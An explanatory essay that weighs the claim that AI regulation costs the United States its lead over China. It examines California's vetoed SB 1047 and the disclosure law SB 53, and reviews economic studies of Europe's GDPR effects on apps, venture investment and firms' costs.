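# Does AI regulation slow innovation and help geopolitical rivals? The case for a light rule against catastrophic risk

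## The claim that AI rules cost the United States its lead

The competitiveness objection is that regulating artificial intelligence at home slows domestic developers and lets a rival country catch up or overtake. In American debates the rival is nearly always China. The argument predates chatbots. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Abiri points out that Mark Zuckerberg's talking points for a 2018 Senate hearing included the warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

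The rules now in dispute concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. Few companies train them. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the Chinese ones include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Several US laws set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 computing operations used in training. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, puts its main duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train frontier models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law targets catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

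A light rule covers few companies and mainly requires published safety plans, risk tests, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. A heavy rule would require an agency to approve each model before its release. People on both sides often argue about "regulation" without saying which kind they mean, and the objection that rules cost the United States its lead is much stronger against a heavy rule than a light one.

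### Who makes the objection

President Donald Trump made this claim several times in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up, and a reporter in Ireland asked Trump about it on 13 September. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), Trump acknowledged that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics. He said the United States was ahead of China and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*, he wrote on his social network the next day that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centers serves China.

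In June 2026 David Sacks, who was the White House's "AI and crypto czar" until that March, said that the United States was six to nine months ahead and that overregulation could erase that lead, as Moriarty (2026) reported in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. Other estimates of the lead differ. Sacks had also blamed regulation in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best. He wrote that Trump had been right to rescind President Biden's executive order on AI, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same" (quoted in Abiri).

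Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said when he announced a hearing in May 2025 that America would beat China if it set out to "outrace them in innovation" and did not burden its developers with European-style rules. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote him in *The AI Race Isn't Real* alongside Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' Senate leader, who warned that a country behind China on AI would fall behind everywhere. Politicians in both parties therefore worry about losing to China, but they agree less on what that means for regulation.

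People who hold this objection can still support some rules. By the autumn of 2026, Cruz was negotiating a bipartisan bill that would let the government block the release of models it deems unsafe, according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), which cites Reuters. In that article, Sacks was alarmed by a different plan, a federal department with the power to review and approve every frontier model, which he predicted Democrats would create after winning the midterm elections. That plan is far more restrictive than a light rule.

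The strongest form of the objection runs roughly like this. Frontier AI adds to military and economic power, and according to the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards for it. The American lead is a matter of months. An American law binds American companies but not Chinese ones, so any delay it causes helps China catch up. Once China is ahead, American caution does little to protect anyone, because the most powerful systems belong to someone else. Trump argued in Ireland that winning would itself help with the risks. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth went further in an order on military AI, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it.

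### Five links

That is several claims at once, and they can come apart. For a given rule, the objection needs all of these to hold:

1. The rule raises developers' costs or delays their work.
2. The cost or delay slows progress at the frontier at home.
3. The rival does not slow down too.
4. The lead shrinks by enough to matter.
5. The loss from a smaller lead outweighs the harm that the rule prevents.

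If someone gives each of the five links an 80% chance of holding, provided that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has a chance of 0.8^5, or about 33%. These figures are only an illustration, and a one-in-three chance of handing military supremacy to a rival would still be worth a lot of trouble to avoid. But someone who finds every link plausible can overestimate how likely the conclusion is.

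The American lead shrinks by the months American developers lose minus the months their rival loses. Suppose the lead is six to nine months, as Sacks puts it, and China loses no time. The word "regulation" covers both a rule that delayed American developers by one week, which would use up roughly 3 or 4% of the lead, and a rule that delayed them by three months, which would use up between a third and a half.

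China may also lose time when America does. Business Standard's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) bases this argument on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace puts China's computing power at about a tenth of America's and thinks this shortage is why its developers lean on distillation. He compares China to a water-skier pulled by a speedboat, who slows when the boat does. The comparison is helpful, but a skier also drifts closer to a boat that stops, and Chinese developers could keep learning from models already on the market while American developers waited. The comparison also leaves out any Chinese progress that doesn't depend on distillation.

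Different cases provide evidence about different parts of the claim. A disclosure law in force, such as SB 53, provides evidence about cost and delay. China's own AI rules are evidence about whether its developers work without restrictions. The pauses that American companies took in 2026 come closest to an experiment on the lead itself, because developers stopped some of their work. Predictions about a bill that never became law show only what people expected, but those expectations can be checked against what happened under similar laws.

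### What counts as a burden

The compliance burden of a rule is the money, staff time, delay and legal exposure it imposes on those it covers, along with the products they decide not to release because of it. For example, a restaurant under a food-safety law buys thermometers, pays a cook to write down fridge temperatures, and closes for a morning when the inspector comes.

The restaurant would have done much of that anyway, because customers who get food poisoning tend not to come back. The law's marginal burden is only what the restaurant would not have done without it. If the cook already checked the fridge twice a day, the temperature rule adds only the work of writing the readings down. Similarly, a law that requires AI developers to test their models for help with biological weapons adds little burden for a company that already runs the test, and much more for one that does not.

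The net burden is the marginal burden minus what the rule saves. If a restaurant chain must file a new national form but can drop three different city forms, its net burden may be negative. For AI companies, the obvious saving would come from replacing many state rules with one federal rule.

AI companies can also face government burdens without an AI statute. In June 2026, a national-security directive from the Commerce Department cut foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone, after what the company says was about 90 minutes' warning. A statute with notice periods might have burdened the company less than the directive did, or it might have added to the directive's burden. Anyone estimating the net burden fairly has to decide which.

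AI rules also differ in whom they cover. A developer-level rule applies to the companies that train AI models, while an application-level rule applies to the businesses and public bodies that use AI for purposes such as hiring or lending. The second group is much larger, so two laws with similar language about risk can differ greatly in how many organizations must comply.

A light developer-level rule applies only to a few very rich companies. It requires them to write a safety plan, run some tests and report what goes wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the cost, very roughly, at 1% of the cost of training a model. The rule might help prevent an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure or an engineered disease, which could kill thousands of people and cause many billions of dollars in damage. Even a modest cut in the chance of such a disaster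 would be worth many times what the rule costs. A disaster would also probably lead to much harsher rules, so companies worried about delay have their own reasons to want a light rule early.

That argument is strongest on money. The 1% figure comes from the budgets of two small testing organizations and from conversations with people who work in AI companies, and money is the resource large developers have most of. The argument is weaker on time, because a company that can easily afford a hundred more testers still cannot recover a month spent waiting for approval to release a finished model.

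Astral Codex Ten cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much new computing power each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China without chip smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and only about twice as much with direct sales of advanced American chips to China. On these numbers, anyone worried about the American lead should worry about chips reaching China long before disclosure rules. The essay complains that Sacks fought the rules while working to loosen the chip controls. That is a fair criticism of his consistency, but it doesn't apply to someone who favors tight chip controls and still argues that AI rules hurt competitiveness.

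### Is there a race to lose?

Some critics question whether AI competition is a race at all. Arbel and Tokson argue that a race needs a finish line and that AI has none. The finish line in the space race was the Moon landing. In military AI, both sides keep building up their capabilities, and one country could win permanently only by using a temporary advantage to conquer or permanently disable the other. Hardly anyone in Washington openly proposes doing that.

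Their second argument is that AI knowledge leaks. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach could succeed, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Anthropic has reported more than 16 million exchanges with its models through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributes to distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies. If the technology spreads this way, faster progress by the leader also speeds up the follower.

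Arbel and Tokson acknowledge exceptions. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and manufacturing skill that nobody can download. Their argument therefore seems to apply to only part of the American lead in AI, which depends on chips as well as on ideas about training that leak quickly.

Abiri reaches a similar conclusion by accepting national security as the goal and asking whether deregulation serves it. He finds that the case for deregulation rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that arriving first makes a country safer on balance. Against the first, he cites a public ranking based on users' comparisons of chatbots' answers, in which the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one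 fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Those figures are dated, and a gap in ratings does not convert neatly into months. But they show the gap narrowing while the United States had very little binding AI law, which fits Marcus's complaint in *An open letter to David Sacks* that China is catching up for reasons other than American regulation.

Abiri's evidence on whether regulation slows innovation is less convincing. He reports that the median review time for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, and that a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut the time to authorization by 40%. Both examples compare a better regulatory procedure with a worse one, while the objection is about having regulation compared with having none. He concedes that bad rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank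 banking law, which he says added over $50 billion a year to banks' costs and burdened small banks most.

If customers switch easily between models, a company gains little lasting commercial advantage from being first. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026, helped by low prices. This is evidence against a winner-take-all market, but usage doesn't show which model is most capable, and the military half of the objection depends on capability. Others question the motives of people who call AI development a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after the presidential inauguration,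 telling Trump that America must win "the AI War". Wang had an interest in saying so, though that doesn't show he was wrong.

The best reply to all this is that a lead matters more as AI becomes more powerful. Astral Codex Ten defends light rules but agrees that anyone who expects AI far beyond human ability should care a great deal about which country gets there first. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Suppose the capability of each country's AI doubles every three months and China is six months behind. Six months is two doublings, so American systems stay four times as capable for as long as the doubling lasts. If each doubling comes faster than the one before, that factor grows, and a six-month lead could become decisive. If growth flattens out, the factor falls towards one and the lead becomes an ordinary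 commercial advantage.

Arbel and Tokson expect progress to flatten, pointing to diminishing returns in earlier technologies and to limits on hardware and electricity. They think China would catch up soon after its own systems entered the same cycle. A reasonable person can reject this forecast. Even if it is wrong, they argue, a system powerful enough to decide the contest between two countries would be extraordinarily dangerous to deploy before anyone knows how to control it. Higher stakes therefore make both the lead and safety more important. Which of the two gains more importance depends on how many weeks of delay a particular rule causes and how much risk it removes.

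## California's SB 1047: predictions about a bill that was vetoed

In 2024 California nearly adopted a rule against AI catastrophe, and opponents raised the full competitiveness objection against it. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 that February. The Senate gave final approval in August by 29 votes to 9, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The industry split over the bill. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Meta and OpenAI as opponents and Anthropic and Elon Musk as cautious supporters.

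### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A covered model that was fine-tuned, or trained further on additional data, counted as a new covered model if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar amounts would rise only with inflation.

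The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

Under the bill, a developer had to secure a model against theft and misuse before training it, build the ability to shut it down fully, and publish a safety and security protocol. The developer could redact the protocol to protect trade secrets and public safety. It chose the protocol's details, but had to describe its tests and say when it would order a shutdown. Before release, it had to run the tests, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to prevent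 critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed a yearly statement. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of learning about them. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

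SB 1047 would have let the attorney general seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $20 million and $60 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so filing a form late would not have triggered them on its own.

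Wiener called the bill "light touch", and so did Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, pointing out that no agency had to approve a model before training or release. But the bill went beyond a light rule because it added audits, the shutdown duty and a legal duty of care.

### Objections to a bill that kept changing

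Many of the best-known objections concerned drafts that the Legislature later changed. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists amended versions dated 3 July, 19 August and 22 August. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener on 2 August, so its letter concerned the July draft. The final text dealt with several of its complaints:

| Complaint about the July draft | Final text |
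|---|---|
| A company officer had to certify a model's risks under penalty of perjury | A senior officer still signed a statement, but with no perjury clause |
| The shutdown duty reached models outside the developer's control | The duty covered only models and copies that the developer controls |
| Fine-tuned models counted whatever they cost | The fine-tuning had to cost more than $10 million |
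| Developers had to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, which the draft barely defined | Developers had to take "reasonable care", with four factors for a court to weigh |
| Competitors could obtain confidential reports through public-records requests | Protocols and audit reports were exempt from the public-records law |

The Nation (2024) lists a warning from critics that the state could jail founders for innocent paperwork mistakes. That was an exaggeration even in July, since perjury requires a willful false statement, as Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged. The warning had no basis in the bill that reached the governor.

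The final text also removed most of the basis for the "kill switch" objection. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had warned that developers would hesitate to build on downloaded programs if they feared the programs could be deleted, CalChamber (2024) reported. The final text did not require anyone to be able to delete a downloaded copy. A startup could still lose access in a shutdown if it used a model running on the developer's own machines. So could a very large customer of a cloud company, because the bill also imposed a shutdown duty on cluster operators.

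Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the bill would burden startups was weak. The firm wrote that even early-stage AI startups routinely spend more than $100 million on training, but its evidence was only that many had raised that much, not that they had spent it on computing for one model. It also counted at least three existing models above the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied to the computing used in fine-tuning, and the firm had counted the models' whole training. Its better point was that training computation was growing about fourfold a year, so the bill would probably have covered more companies over time.

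### Would companies leave, and would China gain?

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, predicted in a letter to Wiener on 21 August that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California (OpenAI 2024). Jeffrey Quesnelle, a founder of Nous Research, wrote in the *Open Letter*, a petition for a veto with 228 signatories, that his company had already begun moving its offices out of the state. He did not say whether it planned to train a $100 million model, and a company that stayed below the thresholds had no need to move.

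Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied that the duties applied to companies doing business in California, so moving would help only a company willing to give up its Californian customers. He added that the same prediction about the state's privacy law had been wrong.

Andreessen Horowitz disputed the legal point. The firm thought developers could avoid the bill by leaving California, because the July draft never mentioned doing business in the state and courts presume that a state's law stops at its borders. The final text didn't mention it either, and defined a developer as anyone who trained a covered model. A court would probably have had to settle the question.

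If Wiener was right, the greater danger was that companies would stay in California but withhold products there. Kwon quoted a warning from Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, that companies might "simply not release models in California". That would have been a real burden on both the companies and Californian users. Bengio and his co-signers thought it absurd to expect large companies to abandon the world's fifth-largest economy over safety tests.

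Opponents also argued that the bill could help China. In a separate open letter, AI entrepreneurs and researchers called it "catastrophic" for innovation and predicted that it would let "places like China take the lead", as quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's column in the Taipei Times. Andreessen Horowitz argued that Chinese companies were catching up so quickly that this was the worst time for new burdens. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), writing after the main August amendments, warned more mildly that the American lead was not guaranteed.

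Neither the two representatives nor OpenAI nor Andreessen Horowitz estimated how many weeks the bill would delay a developer. Without that number, nobody can say whether the American lead would have shrunk enough to matter. The prediction that the bill would drive AI developers out of California also does little to support the argument about China, because an engineer who moves from San Francisco to Austin still works in the United States.

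OpenAI's main complaint was about who should regulate. Kwon wanted federal rules because federal agencies have the expertise on weapons and national security, and because state laws would create a patchwork. Wiener answered that Congress had passed almost no major technology legislation in decades. OpenAI's point is compatible with putting the same duties in a federal law.

### Open weights

A developer that releases a model with open weights publishes the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta released its Llama models this way. Universities and small companies build on such models because they cannot afford to train their own. But once the weights are published, the developer can't see what people do with them, fix the copies or cut off a dangerous user.

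SB 1047's duty of reasonable care extended to "derivatives" of a covered model, including unmodified copies. The developer's tests also had to address what might happen if someone later modified the model, which the bill defined to include removing its safeguards. A developer whose tests had found a dangerous ability would therefore have struggled to justify publishing the weights if the only safeguards were removable.

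The R Street Institute and its allies predicted, based on an earlier draft, that the bill would gradually phase out open models near the frontier. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* quotes Jon Askonas of the Foundation for American Innovation, who said that developers would take on "indefinite liability" for hostile retraining of their models. Even after the bill was amended, Lofgren and Eshoo expected it to push developers towards closed models.

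Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, replied that developers would be liable for a stranger's misuse of a model only if they had failed to take reasonable care. The bill's final text also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model did not cause or materially enable.

Lessig's reply refutes the claim that developers would be automatically liable for whatever strangers do, but not the more modest claim that the same duty is harder for an open developer to meet than for a closed one. A closed developer can watch for misuse and respond to it, while an open developer has to make the model safe before releasing it or keep the weights private.

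This difference in burden partly reflects a difference in risk. Nobody can recall a published model, which is a good reason for caution if the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Lofgren and Eshoo answered that developers elsewhere could publish similar models, which would reach California through the internet anyway. That makes the rule less useful, especially against foreign developers beyond the reach of a Californian court. The loss to research would have depended on how often tests found a dangerous ability, since developers could still have published models that passed.

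The bill's drafting made it harder for an open-weight developer to predict how far it would have had to answer for a stranger's changes to its model. Read literally, the definition of a derivative included a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. That would leave out cheap retraining by a malicious user, but the testing duty had no such limit.

### Paperwork and liability

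A company can estimate in advance what it costs to write a protocol, hire an auditor and report incidents. Much of this cost would not have been new to the companies concerned. Anthropic (2024) noted in a letter to Newsom on 21 August that it, Google and OpenAI already had policies similar to the protocols in the bill. The bill would still have added enforcement, since nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about a voluntary policy.

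The cost of liability is harder to estimate. Suppose a company puts the chance that its model contributes to a $1 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000. If a court would find it at fault half the time, the expected cost is $500,000. If the company can't tell whether its chance of losing is 5% or 95%, the expected cost could be anywhere from $50,000 to $950,000. All of these figures are small compared with the cost of a $100 million training run, and they would be smaller still if the risk were imaginary. Bengio and his co-signers similarly argued that companies that consider the dangers science fiction should not mind being accountable for them.

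But the attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, before any harm had occurred. A company could then have lost months even if its model was harmless. A cautious company might also have delayed a release on its own, because it could not tell what a judge would later call an "unreasonable risk". These delays are the most plausible way the bill could have slowed work at the frontier.

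A court would have weighed four factors: the quality of the company's protocol, how faithfully the company followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the company investigated its risks. These were "relevant but not conclusive", so even a company that did well on all four had no guarantee of winning. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who signed the petition, argued that companies would protect themselves by copying each other and that safety practices would stop improving. The comparison with other developers lends his worry some support, but it would also have favored a company whose protocol was better than the rest.

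Andreessen Horowitz was right that some of the liability in the bill was new. Supporters often replied that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under tort law, the law of compensation for harm, and that is true. But the bill also allowed the attorney general to act before any harm occurred, and it voided contracts that shifted a developer's liability to customers.

Anthropic's judgment is useful because the company weighed both sides in detail and would have had to comply with the bill. After obtaining many of the amendments it asked for, it concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It called the compliance burden feasible and thought that tying liability to the quality of a company's protocol created a good incentive. Its remaining worries included injunctions before harm, ambiguous audit rules and short deadlines for incident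 reports. Anthropic also had an interest in the bill, since a law that made competitors adopt policies like its own would burden them more than it burdened Anthropic. Even so, its worries support the view that uncertain liability was a stronger objection than paperwork.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom's veto message (2024) did not mention China or companies leaving the state. He objected that a threshold based on size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because small, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wrote that any rule should be based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do.

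Newsom worried about curtailing innovation, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. In a statement from his office, Wiener complained that Newsom's veto message had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. The complaint is fair, since covering small models would have put the burden on the companies that opponents wanted to protect. Newsom's point about the setting where a model is used fits hiring or lending better than weapons, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous wherever someone uses it.

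Because of the veto, nobody found out whether the bill would have made companies leave California, withhold models or stop publishing weights. The growth of the state's AI industry since then doesn't show which side was right, because opponents can credit the veto and supporters can say the industry would have grown just as much under the bill.

Newsom announced a group of experts, led by Li, to propose new guardrails. Fortune (2024) noted that Li had been a vocal opponent of the bill and that her AI startup had raised $230 million. The group's report shaped SB 53, the 2025 disclosure law for the largest developers. According to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), SB 53 left out SB 1047's pre-training safety procedures, yearly audits, shutdown duty and penalties based on computing cost.

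## Europe's data protection law: measured effects on investment and new products

The European Union adopted its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016 and began to enforce it on 25 May 2018, whereas SB 1047 never took effect. Opponents of AI rules often cite the GDPR as proof that digital regulation drives away investment and new products, although it isn't an AI law. Economists have measured its effects more thoroughly than those of any other digital rule.

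The GDPR covers personal data, any information about an identifiable person, including their IP address. A company needs a legal ground for using such data, often the person's consent. It must protect the data, keep records of how it uses them, report breaches quickly, and correct or delete a person's data on request. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of yearly revenue, whichever is larger. The law binds organizations in the EU and foreign ones that offer goods or services to people there. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at more than 20 million firms. The law applies to firms of any size, as Jiménez Hernández points out in a presentation of that research, so a two-person app studio has many of the same duties as Google.

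### Did a third of all apps disappear?

The most dramatic result comes from *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps used to leave the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when enforcement began. Around a third of all apps disappeared in the months surrounding the start of enforcement, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

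The apps that left accounted for only about 3.3% of usage, so few people would have missed them. The loss of apps that were never launched may have been bigger. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. Janßen and colleagues therefore think success is close to unpredictable, since a new cost would otherwise mostly deter apps that were going to fail. They estimate that the law would eventually cut the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%, assuming it caused the whole fall in new apps.

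That assumption is hard to test because almost any app can have European users, which leaves no clear comparison group of unaffected apps. Janßen and colleagues compared developers by country. In the year after enforcement began, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left the store. For six countries outside the EU, including India, Japan and Russia, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. Either the GDPR affected developers worldwide or something else caused the exits.

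Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think the fall in the number of apps on Google's store was mostly due to Google's first large purge of outdated apps, which began at about the same time as the GDPR. By their account, the purge followed Google's announcement in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard. The store lost 116,654 apps on a single day in late March 2018, eight weeks before enforcement of the GDPR began. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and its store lost only about a tenth of its apps in the quarters after the GDPR, not much more than in the period before.

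Janßen and colleagues considered Google's policies and concluded that the timing didn't fit, but they didn't discuss this purge. They also showed that apps asking for sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's contacts, were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that asked for none. A privacy law could explain that pattern, but so could Google's removal of apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

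The Oxford critique seriously weakens the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps. It weakens the finding about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues found that the flow of new apps had halved in Apple's store as well. In their 2019 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided against launching an app they had already developed. The GDPR almost certainly deprived consumers of some apps, though nobody has a reliable count.

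Even if the GDPR caused all of the exits, the study would barely support the competitiveness objection, because European developers did no worse than Indian or Japanese ones. The GDPR applies wherever the users are European, so it burdened foreign developers too and could have greatly harmed the app market without giving foreign developers an advantage.

### Venture capital went elsewhere

The evidence on investment is more favorable to the objection. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman studied funding rounds for young technology companies from January 2014 to April 2019. They used difference-in-differences, which takes the change in the EU after the law and subtracts the change in a comparison region over the same period. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the journal's publisher, monthly deals in the EU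 fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result. The fall was about 31% for companies that relied more on data, and companies selling to consumers lost more than those selling to businesses.

The GDPR is a plausible cause, because investment fell most where the law had the most to regulate. The effect was strongest in the first six months, though some of it lasted into 2019. The data end less than a year after enforcement began, so they can't show whether investment recovered later.

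Deals in Europe can fall relative to America while still growing. If they rose by 10% in Europe and 40% in America, the relative fall would be 21%. The think tank ITIF (2018) mistook a relative fall in an early draft of the study for an absolute one, reporting that venture capital invested in EU technology firms had "fallen by more than 50 percent". A deal that moves across the Atlantic also counts twice, because it lowers one region's total and raises the other's. If each region has 100 deals and ten move from Europe to America, Europe loses 10% of its deals but falls by 18% relative to America (90 against 110). Some of the 26.1% could therefore be America's gain. That would still matter to someone worried about rivals, but the figure would overstate how much investment disappeared.

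Foreign investors pulled back most. *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) found that deals involving foreign investors fell by 22.2% relative to the United States, while deals involving investors from the company's own country fell by 12.1%. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6%. It estimated a 13% fall for EU investors, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

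Europe may have become less attractive in 2018 for reasons other than privacy law, so a revised version of that paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), adds a comparison between industries that depend heavily on data and industries that don't. A shock that hit all European startups equally would cancel out. In the data-dependent industries, they still found a 19.2% relative fall in funding rounds that had American investors and no European partner. This is probably the most convincing of the investment results, though it covers only one kind of deal.

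The 2021 article's conclusion supports part of the competitiveness objection. A country with lax data rules may attract investment that a stricter country loses, so each country has a reason to stay lax even if all would be better off under a common strict rule. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The three economists warn that their results may not generalize to other laws, but the logic would apply to any rule that investors can avoid by moving their money.

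### A large effect on data, a small one on costs

Demirer and colleagues studied tens of thousands of firms between 2015 and 2021, using records from a large cloud-computing company. They compared European firms with American firms in the same industry, excluding multinationals so that each firm was clearly either covered by the GDPR or not. Two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 25.7% less data than comparable American firms and used 15.4% less computing.

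Firms cut back on both data and computing because the two work together. Demirer and colleagues estimate that if data became 10% more expensive relative to computing, firms would reduce their ratio of data to computing by only about 3 to 4%. They inferred from the changes in what firms used how much the GDPR had raised the cost of data, then calculated how much that added to firms' production costs.

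| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

The figures in the second column are much smaller because firms spend far more on computing than on storing data, and far more on wages and equipment than on either. The last step, from data and computing costs to all production costs, is a rough calculation that uses some numbers from other research. The small percentages still add up to about €18.1 billion a year across the EU firms in these industries.

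A low estimate of a rule's cost doesn't guarantee that investors will ignore it. Europe's data protection law raised software firms' costs by well under 1% but could still cut venture deals by a quarter. Demirer and colleagues measured only variable costs, which rise and fall with a firm's output. Their estimate leaves out any effect on innovation, as well as one-time legal bills, which matter much more to a startup that has no revenue yet. Investors also had to guess which products regulators would accept. Jia and colleagues note that courts had hardly tested the law's vaguer standards and that small companies were waiting to see how the big platforms would comply.

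### Why fixed costs favor large firms

A fixed cost is one that hardly changes with a firm's size, such as a lawyer's opinion on whether a product is legal. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put the cost of complying with the GDPR at about $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. A hypothetical small business with $20 million in revenue would therefore pay 8.5% of its revenue, while a large one with $10 billion would pay 0.7%. In the cloud data, too, the cost of data rose less for larger firms.

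The law can shift business from smaller companies to larger ones. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2020), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied more than 27,000 popular websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of these suppliers for EU users fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated, mostly among suppliers that use personal data. A review of earlier research by Janßen and colleagues describes the fall in the use of suppliers as temporary. Websites may also trust a well-known supplier to know the law, which would help large companies even if compliance cost every supplier the same.

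Lawmakers often respond by exempting small firms, but an exemption gives firms just below the size limit a reason not to grow. Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen studied this problem in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2021), using data on French firms. Many French labor regulations take effect when a firm reaches 50 employees. The economists found that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below this threshold. When demand for their products rose, firms just below it also increased their innovation less than other firms did. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the regulations reduced French innovation by about 5.4%. The loss was in incremental improvements, while more radical inventions seemed unaffected.

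### Is regulation why Europe is behind?

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), the law professor Anu Bradford attributes Europe's lag behind the United States to factors other than regulation: shallow capital markets, a digital market still divided by national borders and languages, bankruptcy laws that punish failed founders, and less success in attracting talented immigrants.

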